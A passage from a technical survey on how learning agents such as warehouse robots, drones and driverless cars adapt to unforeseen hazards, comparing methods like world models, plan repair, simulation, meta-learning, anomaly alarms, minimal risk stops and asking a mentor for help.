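WorldCloner needed roughly half as many steps as PPO. Where the old behaviour stopped working, it was no faster than DreamerV2, and with the changed key it was much slower. It used far less computation than DreamerV2, which saves processing time but doesn't prevent any accidents. After the lava became deadly, WorldCloner made 1.78 million policy updates and DreamerV2 made 756 million.

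The deadly lava most resembles a new danger, and a million steps is a lot of experience. According to Balloch, an episode in these grids lasts at most 640 steps by default, so WorldCloner needed at least 1,670 episodes. Its rules can change after one observation, but its policy is a neural network that changes only a little with each update. The policy also had to learn a longer route that it had not needed before. In some runs, WorldCloner and DreamerV2 both found the new route early but could not stick to it.

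A planner that chose actions directly from the rules could respond to a correction immediately. It would need accurate rules, which are easy to get in a grid. In an empty grid, WorldCloner's rules predicted the next state almost perfectly after about 2,000 steps. But WorldCloner is given each object's type, colour and position, whereas a robot would first have to work these out from its camera.

The harmless lava shows how a wrong model can keep an agent from discovering the model's error. DreamerV2's model kept predicting that lava was deadly, so the policy avoided it and never collected evidence that it was harmless, even after 2.5 million steps. This error only wastes time, but if a model wrongly predicts that a floor is safe, imagined practice will reinforce the dangerous behaviour until real accidents correct the model.

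Balloch's thesis repeats these results and adds a method called DOPS, which chooses different training data for different parts of a Dreamer-type system. The world model trains mainly on experiences that it predicts badly or has rarely used. The part that chooses actions trains on the two-thirds of imagined sequences with the smallest errors in predicted reward, and the part that estimates future reward trains on the two-thirds with the largest. When the thighs of a simulated walking robot shrank from 0.3 to 0.175 metres, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as a system that sampled its data at random. An earlier sampling method adapted about as fast as DOPS. Better use of stored data therefore seems to help, but by much less than the factor of 100 needed to learn from one encounter instead of 100.

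### Repairing only the part that broke

A robot that has started to slip on wet floors can still find its shelves and its charger. Retraining its whole policy wastes experience and may damage those skills.

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with an agent that, like the hybrids in *NovelGym*, follows a plan and uses reinforcement learning only where a step fails. The agent saves each routine it learns in case the same step fails again. While learning, it earns 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the plan can continue. It loses one point per step, and 350 points if it gets past the obstacle in a way that makes the goal unreachable, for instance by using up materials. When exploring, it favours new actions and the action that failed, since these are most likely to matter.

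The task was again to craft a pogo stick. The table compares one version of RAPid-Learn with an ordinary agent that mastered the original task and then continued training with PPO.

| Change | RAPid-Learn: steps | RAPid-Learn: success | Continued training: steps | Continued training: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 | 95% | did not converge | n/a |
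| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must fetch | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| The agent must scrape planks from trees | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

Where both agents adapted, RAPid-Learn was 10 to 44 times as fast, but its routines were not always more reliable. In the last row, it failed twice as often as the agent that continued training. Another version of RAPid-Learn learned to fetch the axe in only 1,300 steps, but then failed 15% of the time. For a dangerous event, it may be worth going through more encounters to get a lower failure rate.

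The advantage also doesn't appear reliably in other tests. With a burning crafting table, RAPid-Learn needed about one-nineteenth as many steps as continued training, but the hybrids in *NovelGym* were slower than continued training.

Like those hybrids, RAPid-Learn ignores a danger that doesn't interrupt its plan. It also assumes that the agent can safely keep trying, which is true of a locked door but not of an icy ramp.

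*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes a later system from some of the same researchers that also reacts when a prediction is wrong. The agent chooses whether to investigate the surprise at once or finish its task first. The researchers sort novelties by their effect on the task. A prohibitive novelty makes every plan the agent knows fail, an obstructive one makes an action fail, a beneficial one allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance offers no improvement. By these definitions, a wet floor that injures people without delaying deliveries would be a nuisance. The designers can prevent that classification by making it part of the agent's goal to avoid injuries.

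### Overriding a trained network

*Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) presents NAPPING, a method that repairs part of a policy without needing a written plan. It leaves the trained network unchanged and adds overrides for situations in which the network's choices no longer work. If a car's brakes weaken, for example, the car should learn to brake earlier behind a slow vehicle without changing the rest of its driving.

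After each action, a scoring function written by the designers rates the result. If the score is too low, the program marks a region of similar situations and tries other actions there, discarding those that score badly. If the replacement action later fails somewhere in the region, the program divides the region in two. It then assigns each new situation to the region whose recorded failure is more similar in the network's internal representation.

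Xue and colleagues usually gave agents 40 episodes before a change and 40 after it. In Cart-Pole, they changed gravity, the length of the pole and other quantities by up to a factor of ten. The median score of PPO agents with NAPPING returned to the maximum in fewer than ten episodes, although these agents could not begin adapting until after the fifth. Agents that only continued training did not adapt. The median does not show how agents did in the hardest cases, some of which may have been impossible.

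In Angry Birds, where players knock down structures to destroy pigs, the share of levels that agents passed fell from over 90% to below 40% after the change, then recovered to about 80%. It did not recover when the game added a bone that agents also had to destroy. Agents in *NovPhy* (2023), another test of physical reasoning, learned less than people did from the same number of tasks.

The result was less reassuring in CrossRoad, the test most like traffic. A player has to cross a road on which eight cars have changed speed, direction or position. Agents with NAPPING succeeded about half the time, and their other attempts ended in a collision or ran out of time. The other methods did much worse and learned nothing useful.

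The scoring function scores only the immediate result of an action, so it can give a good score to one that causes a crash several steps later. Also, the first time an action fails, NAPPING overrides it in every situation where the network would have chosen it, and tries alternatives. After braking fails once on ice, a car using NAPPING might try something other than braking at the next red light. A developer would have to limit these trials to actions that are safe to test.

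### Manufacturing encounters in simulation

In a simulator, a crash harms nobody, and the developer can make the danger appear as often as necessary. This helps because real critical events are rare and expensive to collect, as *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) notes.

One way to get more encounters is to change where simulated episodes begin. *Safety with Agency* (2025) trained a safety filter, which corrects a driver's steering and braking, in a racing simulator. The simulator normally restarts the car at a standstill, where a safety filter has little to do. So the study used a fast-driving policy to bring the car up to speed, then forced it into hazardous positions. This saved training time and gave the filter practice in the situations where it was most needed.

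*Dense reinforcement learning* goes further by cutting the uneventful parts out of the training data. It is a response to the problem of rarity that Liu and Feng described. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the following procedure:

1. Average several existing estimates of the crash risk in each state. A state is critical if the average is above zero.
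2. Start each simulated episode from a randomly chosen critical state.
3. Delete the uncritical states from the resulting sequence and join up those that remain.
4. Pass information about a crash backwards along the shortened sequence, updating the estimate for each state from the one that follows it.

Suppose a one-minute drive contains 1,200 steps, of which 30 are critical. Once the program cuts the other steps, information about a crash has to travel back through at most 30 states, and the program makes no updates for empty road. This assumes that the critical states alone predict a hazardous outcome about as well as the full sequence does, as *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process* (2024) states explicitly in describing a similar method for underground car parks. The assumption would be false if, for example, the program had deleted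 the moment when the car passed a warning sign a minute earlier.

The 2024 procedure for automated vehicles trains the simulated traffic around the car, rather than the car itself, to produce informative tests. *AuthSim* (2025) likewise trains other vehicles to attack the car under test in realistic ways, and switches the role of attacker between vehicles so that the challenge continues. These methods find situations that the car handles badly, but the car still has to learn what to do in them.

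*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) describes a newer method that trains the car and its opponent together. The opponent looks for moments when a disturbance would cause an accident, and the car learns to drive safely and efficiently despite these disturbances. The argument for concentrating on these moments is that a car under constant attack learns to be too cautious everywhere.

All of these methods depend on someone knowing what to simulate. A warehouse simulator with only dry floors can generate millions of near-collisions with shelves without making a robot slip. Deleting states can also remove dangerous ones from the data, because a state is dropped if its estimated crash risk is zero, even when the estimate is wrong. Xue and colleagues make a similar point about a walking robot that learned in a simulator to cope with different loads, terrain and friction. They say it can handle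 "known unknowns", meaning quantities its designers thought to vary.

For an event that nobody foresaw, at least one encounter has to happen in the real world. In the running example, simulation might then replace most of the other 99. But if the developer needs 20 real encounters to measure how slippery the floor is, simulation can replace at most 80, and it reduces the total only if it adds less than 80 hours to the delay.

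### Training an agent to adapt quickly

*Meta-learning* trains a model, usually on many related tasks, to perform well after a little more training, whereas ordinary training optimises for immediate performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) applies it to an agent that must learn new goals without entering danger zones.

The agent moved around a flat area with four hazardous zones, which its sensors could detect. Its goal was at one of four points, but it couldn't see which and had to find out from its rewards. The agent had two neural networks. The policy network learned during the agent's life, while an "instinct" network stayed fixed. In each direction of movement, the agent combined the policy's action a_p with the instinct's action a_i as

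s·a_p + (1 − s)·a_i.

The instinct network also set s, a number between 0 and 1 that determined whether the policy (s near 1) or the instinct (s near 0) was in control.

An evolutionary algorithm chose the fixed parameters of the instinct network and the starting parameters of the policy. Each generation had 480 candidates, and the best tenth became the parents of the next. Every candidate practised for 2,000 steps on each of the four goals, so one generation used 3.84 million simulated steps. The evolved agent needed about 4,000 steps and one training update to adapt to a goal. It averaged 0.05 safety violations while learning, compared with 75.9 for an agent that started from random parameters.

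The instinct network was not enough to keep the agent safe on its own. When Grbic and Risi paired it with a random policy, the agent averaged 33.4 violations. Meta-learning without an instinct network produced only 0.03 violations, but the agent often failed to get near its goal. With both a meta-learned policy and the instinct network, the agent could reach its goals safely. A developer who replaces the policy would need to test the instinct network again with the new one.

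These experiments changed the goals but not the hazards. Goel, Shukla and colleagues observe that meta-learning suits new tasks that resemble the training tasks, but fails to adapt to sudden changes in how the environment works. With meta-learning, as with simulation, most of the learning happens before deployment, so the designers still have to anticipate the kind of danger.

### Keeping a lesson in notes

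A language-model agent starts with much broader prior knowledge. Its training text probably covers ice, worn brakes and wet floors, so it may recognise a danger that its developers never simulated. It can also learn from an accident without changing its parameters. Suppose a robot slips near a loading dock and the agent writes a note that the floor there is slippery after cleaning. At the next encounter, the software can add this note to the model's *context*, the text the model processes before choosing an action. The note can also help at a different dock, unlike an entry in a table of exact states.

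A recorded failure prevents the next one only if the agent notices the failure, identifies its cause, retrieves the note in time and acts on it. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four work about 81% of the time. The fleet in the running example would then be unprotected in about 1,600 of its 8,760 encounters a year. In practice, a failed retrieval may affect only one encounter, whereas a mistaken diagnosis makes the note useless until someone corrects it.

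The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that notes preserve much, but not all, of what a model learns, since GPT-6.2 Astra did better on the setup that also preserved its reasoning. The scores don't measure how often a model repeated a mistake it had already recorded.

A developer can measure that by letting the agent fail once and save its notes, then starting new sessions with the same hazard in a different place. The repeat-failure rate is the share of these sessions in which the agent fails again. The test should include hundreds of unrelated notes, since retrieval is easy when there is only one. A comparison group without the note about the hazard would show how much of the success comes from the model's general knowledge.

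When a lesson is too important to depend on a model retrieving and following a note, the developer can turn it into a rule in the control software, such as a speed limit near every dock for an hour after cleaning. The diagnosis behind the rule still has to be right. Shperberg and colleagues hope that accident investigations will similarly produce rules that cover a whole family of mistakes.

Notes are also easier to inspect than network parameters, and a person can delete a wrong one. But if a fleet shares its notes automatically, a wrong note reaches every robot as fast as a correct one. The later discussion of updates covers whether deployed agents should update themselves this way.

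### Matching the method to the hazard

A developer can combine several of these methods because they work at different speeds. After the first slip, the fleet could block the same action at the same spot within seconds and add a note about similar floors within minutes. Engineers could spend the following days reproducing the accident in a simulator and retraining the policy. The table lists the conditions each method requires.

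| Method | Must the state recur exactly? | Must the cause be identifiable? | Is a simulator necessary? | What can a fleet share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of forbidden actions | Yes | Yes, down to the action at fault | No, but it helps to find the cause | The table, immediately |
| Learned shield | No | Yes, to label the examples | No | The examples and the classifier |
| World model with imagined practice | No | No, but the model must include the relevant features | No, the model takes its place | The corrected model |
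| Planner with learned repairs | No | Only the step of the plan that failed | Only if practice is dangerous | The new routine |
| Overrides for a trained network | No | No, but the harm must show up at once | Only if practice is dangerous | The overrides, if the networks are identical |
| Simulated critical events | No | Yes, well enough to reproduce it | Yes | The retrained policy |
| Meta-learning | No | No, but the hazard must resemble those in training | Yes, if training involves danger | The starting parameters |
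| Notes for a language model | No | Yes, well enough to describe it | No | The notes, immediately |

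## Responding before the event has been learned

An agent is unprepared for its first encounter with a new danger, and usually for several more, however fast it learns. In each of these encounters, it has to notice that something is wrong and then choose an action without knowing which is best.

Maguire and colleagues attempt both steps with a separate emergency module that monitors a trained agent and, after an alarm, takes over its controls for 30 time steps. The module needs almost no information about the danger, not even what the obstacle is or that hitting it would be bad.

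### An alarm for unfamiliar images

The alarm uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network has to learn what its training images have in common. Maguire and colleagues trained theirs on 72,000 images from an hour of simulated driving in a city without obstacles. The network could then rebuild an empty street well, but not a street with a vending machine in it. The *reconstruction error* is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images.

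This error varies a little even on an empty street, so the designers need a threshold above its normal range. One option is the value that 99.5% of normal errors stay below, which was 35.65 on one road. At 20 frames a second, however, a normal frame would still exceed it about every ten seconds.

At each step, the module therefore fits a quadratic curve to the last 15 errors, which cover three-quarters of a second, and extends the curve seven steps ahead. The alarm sounds if the last three predicted errors all exceed the threshold. This can give the car up to a third of a second more to react, but false alarms are still a problem. If the newest error is one unit too high, the prediction for seven steps ahead rises by about 1.7 units. Requiring three high predictions helps only a little, because all three lie on the same curve.

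### Choosing 30 actions in 1.5 seconds

After the alarm, the module chooses two numbers at every step. One controls speed, from full braking to full throttle, and the other controls steering, from full left to full right. The module then measures how fast the reconstruction error is rising and looks for actions that slow the rise. It uses the rate of increase because the error itself may go up whatever the car does. If the car is too close to steer around an obstacle, the obstacle will fill more and more of the image, but braking makes this happen more slowly.

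The search method is *Bayesian optimisation*, which suits problems where each trial is expensive. After every action, the program updates its estimate of how well each possible action would work, and how uncertain that estimate is. Similar actions inform each other, so if hard braking helps, the program expects slightly softer braking to help too. It then picks the action with the highest value of

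μ(a) + √(β σ²(a)),

where μ(a) is the expected benefit of action a, σ²(a) is the variance of that estimate, and β sets how much uncertainty counts in an action's favour. With a large β, the program explores actions it knows little about. With β at zero, it exploits the action that looks best so far.

An emergency leaves little time to explore, so Maguire and colleagues started β at 0.07 and reduced it to zero by the fifth step. The car tried different actions for a quarter of a second, then used what it had found. The program also penalised results more as they aged, because an action that helped eight metres from an obstacle may not help at two.

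### How often the car avoided the obstacle

The tests used nine stationary obstacles in CARLA, a driving simulator. Without the emergency response, the car followed the road and hit the obstacle every time. The table shows how often the car avoided a collision with the emergency response and with random actions.

| Roads | Response at 20 km/h | Random at 20 km/h | Response at 30 km/h | Random at 30 km/h |
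|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved roads (4 scenarios) | 67.5% | 19% | 52% | 22.5% |
| Other roads (5 scenarios) | 74% | 28% | 82% | 27% |
| All nine | 71% | 24% | 68.8% | 25% |

The response clearly did better than chance, which supports the idea that making images more familiar can lead a car away from danger. Curves were harder, especially at the higher speed, because the car sometimes swerved to the side that required a sharper turn. The worst case was a car parked on a curve, where the response succeeded in only 25% of runs at 30 km/h.

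The tests make it hard to tell how well the whole system would work on a real road. In the slower test, the researchers set a separate alarm threshold for each scenario, between 29 and 38, after looking at the normal errors. A deployed car would need a suitable threshold for every road. In the faster test, they triggered the response by hand, so those results don't measure detection.

Detection was also late. The alarm sounded about eight metres from the obstacle on average. A car at 20 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, slightly less than the 1.5 seconds the response lasts.

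Maguire and colleagues did not test a car that simply brakes as hard as it can, which would have been the most useful comparison. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is possible on a dry road, stops from 20 km/h in 2.2 metres. If the simulated car can brake about that well, full braking at the alarm might have prevented nearly all the collisions in the slower test. The researchers were trying to demonstrate a principle, not to build the best obstacle-avoidance system, but a developer choosing an interim policy should try full braking first.

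### When familiar does not mean safe

The method assumes that familiar situations are safer than unfamiliar ones, which is often true. For example, a drone that loses control in the disturbed air near the ground can recover by climbing back to the conditions it was built for. But the assumption can fail at both steps, noticing and choosing.

A danger may look ordinary. Clear water on a polished floor changes few pixels, so a warehouse robot could start to slip before its reconstruction error rises. Even an image that is very different from the training data may not raise the error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain why with simple networks. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 10, such as (2, 2) or (7, 7). A network can compress each pair into one number and rebuild it by writing that number twice.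 It will then rebuild (1,000, 1,000) perfectly, although that pair is far outside the range of its training data. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders can perfectly rebuild some anomalies at any distance from normal data, and they found similar failures in more complex networks trained on real images. Lowering the threshold doesn't help if the error for a danger is as low as the error for an empty street. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail* (2026) still describes the assumption behind these detectors as generally unreliable.

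Commercial driverless cars also fail to respond cautiously to some visible dangers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November after three of them entered an active construction closure. The state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures. *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the head of the US road-safety regulator had written to the whole industry in July about cars that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and fire. Neither report gives the technical cause, so the cars may have missed the signs of danger or noticed them and responded badly.

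The method can choose the wrong action when the safe way out is unfamiliar. A car that has only encountered roads may have to escape onto a grass verge. The verge raises the reconstruction error, so the method may steer the car back towards the obstacle. An action can also make the image familiar without removing the danger. In the simulated tests, the error dropped when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left its view, and the turn also avoided the collision. But a robot arm with a camera attached could lower its error by pointing the camera away from a worker's hand while still moving towards the hand.

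Newer detectors use more than pixels. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents two failure detectors for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. One detector measures how far the activity in the model's last layer is from its activity on the training data. Neither needs examples of failures, and each catches failures that the other misses. The paper also proposes a score that combines accuracy with how quickly the alarm comes, which is sensible because a correct alarm one metre from an obstacle may be useless.

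### Stopping as the default

The simplest response to an alarm is one that the designers chose in advance. For driverless cars, this is usually to slow down, pull over if possible and stop, which doesn't require understanding the danger or searching for an action. Driving standards call the result a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

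A "minimal" risk can still be unacceptable. According to the same paper, even a stopped car is not in a safe state if the remaining risk is above the accepted limit.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the approach assumes that less movement means less risk and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car out of the way. The paper doesn't attribute any of the deaths to the delay, but an ambulance crew at such a scene has no time to spare.

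Many vehicles may also stop for the same reason at the same time. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked traffic. During a 2024 storm in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over where they partly blocked the road, including on a ramp. Tandon and colleagues collected these cases from news reports and public records. Nobody files a report when a stop prevents a crash, so the cases show that stopping can be dangerous but not how often it is.

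A stop that is safe at first can also become unsafe as traffic changes. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of what happens after these stops, recommends ending them as soon as possible. It suggests a car could drive on slowly to a better place, or avoid roads where stopping would be too dangerous, even if it can normally drive on them. A warehouse company could similarly mark the ramps and fire exits where its robots must never stop.

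### Written rules and learned caution

Unlike the learned shields discussed earlier, a shield that enforces written rules doesn't need to learn from accidents. One useful rule is that a robot must always be able to stop within the clear space ahead of it. This rule applies to vending machines, motorcycles and anything else the sensors can detect, whether or not the robot has encountered it before.

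But the rule can fail when its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs one metre to stop. If a wet floor reduces its braking to a quarter of that, it needs four metres. A robot that keeps two metres clear obeys the rule but still hits the shelf. More mathematical safety filters have the same weakness. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* that these filters need precise models and explicitly defined failure regions.

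A conservative fallback policy can take over when the agent is unsure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that uses a learned world model to decide when to override the ordinary policy. It switches to the fallback if the predicted state looks unsafe or the model is too uncertain about the prediction. But the fallback is also learned, so it may not work well in situations its training didn't cover.

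Other researchers train the agent itself to be cautious. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes an agent that practises in many environments, where it learns how uncertain its predictions are. In a new environment, the agent chooses actions with a low estimated chance of catastrophe, and it becomes more confident as it collects data. The paper's example is a planetary rover that uses its experience of varied terrain on Earth.

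*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) focuses instead on uncertainty about the reward. Its agent uses several neural networks to predict how good each outcome would be, and plans for the more pessimistic predictions. Suppose stopping is worth 0, and five networks predict values of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −5 for driving on. The average is 0.6, so an ordinary agent would drive on, but an agent that plans for the worst prediction would stop. The method needs no task-specific safety rule, but it fails if all the networks make the same mistake.

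Caution of this kind has worked better in simple worlds than in complicated ones. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) combined the predictions of several networks and added a classifier that blocked dangerous actions. In a small grid world, this greatly reduced the number of catastrophes in unfamiliar layouts. In CoinRun, a more varied platform game, similar methods made no significant difference. The networks' uncertainty still helped to predict whether a catastrophe would occur within a few steps, so an agent could use it to decide when to call for help.

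### Reasoning about an anomaly in real time

A language model's general knowledge also covers dangers such as a burning roof, and warnings such as a diver's flag, which means people are underwater. But it is difficult to get an answer from the model in time.

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) gave a drone a fast anomaly detector and a slow language model. The detector compares a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier, uneventful flights, and can do this 20 times a second. If it finds nothing similar, the language model decides whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which prepared response to use. Until the language model answers, the drone makes only movements that keep every prepared response possible, which in practice usually means slowing down.

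The second stage is needed because the detector raises so many false alarms. Its threshold flags about 5% of normal observations, which would produce one false alarm a second if the checks were independent.

In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone whose planner allowed for the language model's delay always reached the landing area the model had chosen. A planner that kept a fallback ready but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%. The 100% success rate does not measure whether the model chose the right landing area. In a separate test with written scenes, GPT-4 missed 11% of the dangerous anomalies and reacted unnecessarily to 10% of the harmless ones.

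The simulation also assumed that an answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues measured the delay with the drone's own computer, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to generate its reasoning and answer. A car at 20 km/h would travel about 105 metres in that time.

Ganai and colleagues avoid most of this delay by doing the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. While the drone flies normally, one model takes about six seconds to mark possible landing places, and another takes four to 16 seconds to list general kinds of danger, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". When an alarm sounds, the drone only has to compare its surroundings with this list (0.011 seconds) and plan a safe route (1.28 seconds). The comparison can also recognise dangerous combinations. For a walking robot, a person standing on a ladder is a hazard, even though a person or a ladder alone may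 be harmless.

In simulation, this system found and followed a safe route to a roof more than 90% of the time, failing only when hazards occupied every roof. Its ability to recognise danger depended heavily on which model compared the descriptions. The best model for boats averaged 97% accuracy across safe and unsafe scenes, but only 73% on data from a walking robot in a room under construction, where another model reached 90%. A developer with no examples of the new danger might not know which model to choose.

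Even 1.28 seconds is too long for some emergencies. The car in the 2021 tests would have covered seven of its eight metres before a plan was ready. A fast machine therefore needs an immediate response, such as braking, and can use the reasoning to decide what to do next.

Boats usually have more time. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) gave 40 harbour scenes to language models that can interpret images. The scenes showed diver's flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. In each one, the models could hold the boat's position or choose one of up to 15 short routes that a program had already checked for obstacles. At least 11 people judged which choices were acceptable in each scene. The best model took about 16 seconds and chose an acceptable action in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position. With only 40 scenes, the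 model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%.

The ten fire scenes show why staying put is not always the best default. Over a simulated minute at one knot, the model's choices moved the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while holding position gained no distance and keeping to the original course brought the boat 4.3 metres closer. The models did worst when the clue was small, and often overlooked a diver's flag or mistook it for an ordinary buoy. They were better at describing a danger than at picking a route away from it.

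All these language models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably judge the scenes better, but not necessarily faster, because models often improve their answers by reasoning for longer. A developer has to measure both accuracy and speed on the actual machine.

### What a safer interim policy is worth

The table uses the running example to compare the effects of a better first response and faster learning. It starts from 1,000 robots, a 14-day delay and a 5% chance of harm per encounter, and changes one number at a time.

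| Change | Encounters | Expected harmful encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 436 | 21.8 |
| Learn from 50 encounters instead of 100 | 386 | 19.3 |
| Learn from a single encounter | 337 | 16.9 |
| Halve the release delay | 268 | 13.4 |
| Halve the chance of harm per encounter | 436 | 10.9 |
| Reduce the chance of harm to 1% | 436 | 4.4 |

Halving the chance of harm, p, prevents more accidents than learning from a single encounter would. In general, halving p prevents half of all accidents, while faster learning can prevent only those that happen during the K encounters needed to learn. So halving p prevents more accidents than even instant learning when more encounters happen during the release delay than during learning. Getting the expected number of accidents below one would take a response that prevents more than 95% of the harm, whereas the 2021 method prevented 71% of collisions in its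 slower test.

A safer response has drawbacks that this table leaves out. The 1,000 robots work a total of 436,000 hours during the interim period. If each robot stops needlessly once every ten hours, there will be 43,600 needless stops. Suppose the response prevents about 17 harmful encounters by lowering the chance of harm per encounter from 5% to 1%. If one needless stop in 10,000 causes an accident, the stops add about four accidents, and the response is still worth having. If one in 2,500 does, they add about 17, which cancels the benefit.

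Caution can also slow learning. A robot that stops at the edge of every wet patch learns little about how to cross one, so K may rise. With a 1% chance of harm, the company would still be better off with caution unless K rose from 100 to more than about 1,800.

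## Asking a person what to do

An agent that can ask for help can learn the right action without trying the wrong ones. Suppose the robot in the running example reaches its first wet floor and asks a supervisor, who tells it to go around. The robot learns a correct action in one encounter without slipping, whereas learning from its own results would take 100 encounters. Asking can also keep an agent from having to try everything, which by the theorem would eventually destroy it, because the supervisor can rule out a fatal action that nobody has tried.

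Researchers call the supervisor a *mentor*, which can be a person or another system. The benefit of asking depends on the mentor already knowing what to do. If the danger is also new to the mentor, the answer may be no better than the robot's own guess.

### Why one bad round matters so much

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often such an agent has to ask. The agent faces T situations, one per round. In each, it either acts alone or asks the mentor, who shows it an action that it then takes. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, provided none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of getting through all T rounds without one. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but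 not how likely it was.

Suppose two robots each go through 100 rounds, and the payoff in each round is the chance of surviving it. The first robot's payoff is 0.99 every time. The second's is 0 in one round and 1 in the other 99. Both payoffs total 99, so an ordinary learning algorithm would rate the robots equally. But the first robot has a 37% chance of surviving all 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the second has none.

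Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The regret requirement is stricter than in ordinary online learning, where only the average regret per round has to approach zero.

### When occasional questions are not enough

In general, no algorithm can achieve both aims. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an example in which each situation is a point on a line divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so an answer about one doesn't help with the others.

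Suppose there are 10,000 sections, with a risk that peaks at 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 90% of the sections unexplored, and in those it can only guess and is wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly avoid it.

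This agent could have avoided catastrophe by asking once in every section, which would have taken only 10,000 questions. But for any algorithm whose rate of asking approaches zero, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of questions and more slowly than the number of rounds. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then falls towards zero, so in the worst case an agent must either keep asking or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

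### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar situations

That example is hard because the mentor's policy consists of a growing number of unrelated pieces. Plaut and colleagues also prove that regret and the rate of asking can both approach zero with a simpler mentor, one whose policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary online setting.

Any class with a finite limit on mistakes, of the kind Littlestone studied, qualifies. Some classes without such a limit also qualify, provided the situations are not too concentrated around points that an adversary picks. An example is the rule that objects above some unknown weight are dangerous.

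For a choice between two actions, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Give equal weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. If there are infinitely many, use a finite set that approximates them.
2. In a small, random share of rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In other rounds, pick a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it recommends.
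4. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is close enough, take the action. Otherwise, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does and record the answer.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each departure can be. The check uses only situations where the mentor chose the action the agent is considering, so a hundred answers telling a robot to go around wet patches do not count as evidence that driving across one is safe.

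The check relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) the payoff of action a there. For any two situations x and x′, the assumption is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a constant. If L is 0.01 and a recorded situation is half a unit away, copying the mentor's action from it lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.005. For a longer series of rounds, the algorithm demands closer matches, which is how the total risk can shrink even though the agent makes more decisions.

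Whether the assumption holds depends on the measure of similarity. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on width alone would wrongly treat the two as alike. The agent needs a reliable way to tell how much a situation differs from earlier ones, though it does not need to know L. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a single departure from the mentor's policy could otherwise be fatal, and no agent can avoid every departure without asking too often.

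### Doing a useful job when mistakes are permanent

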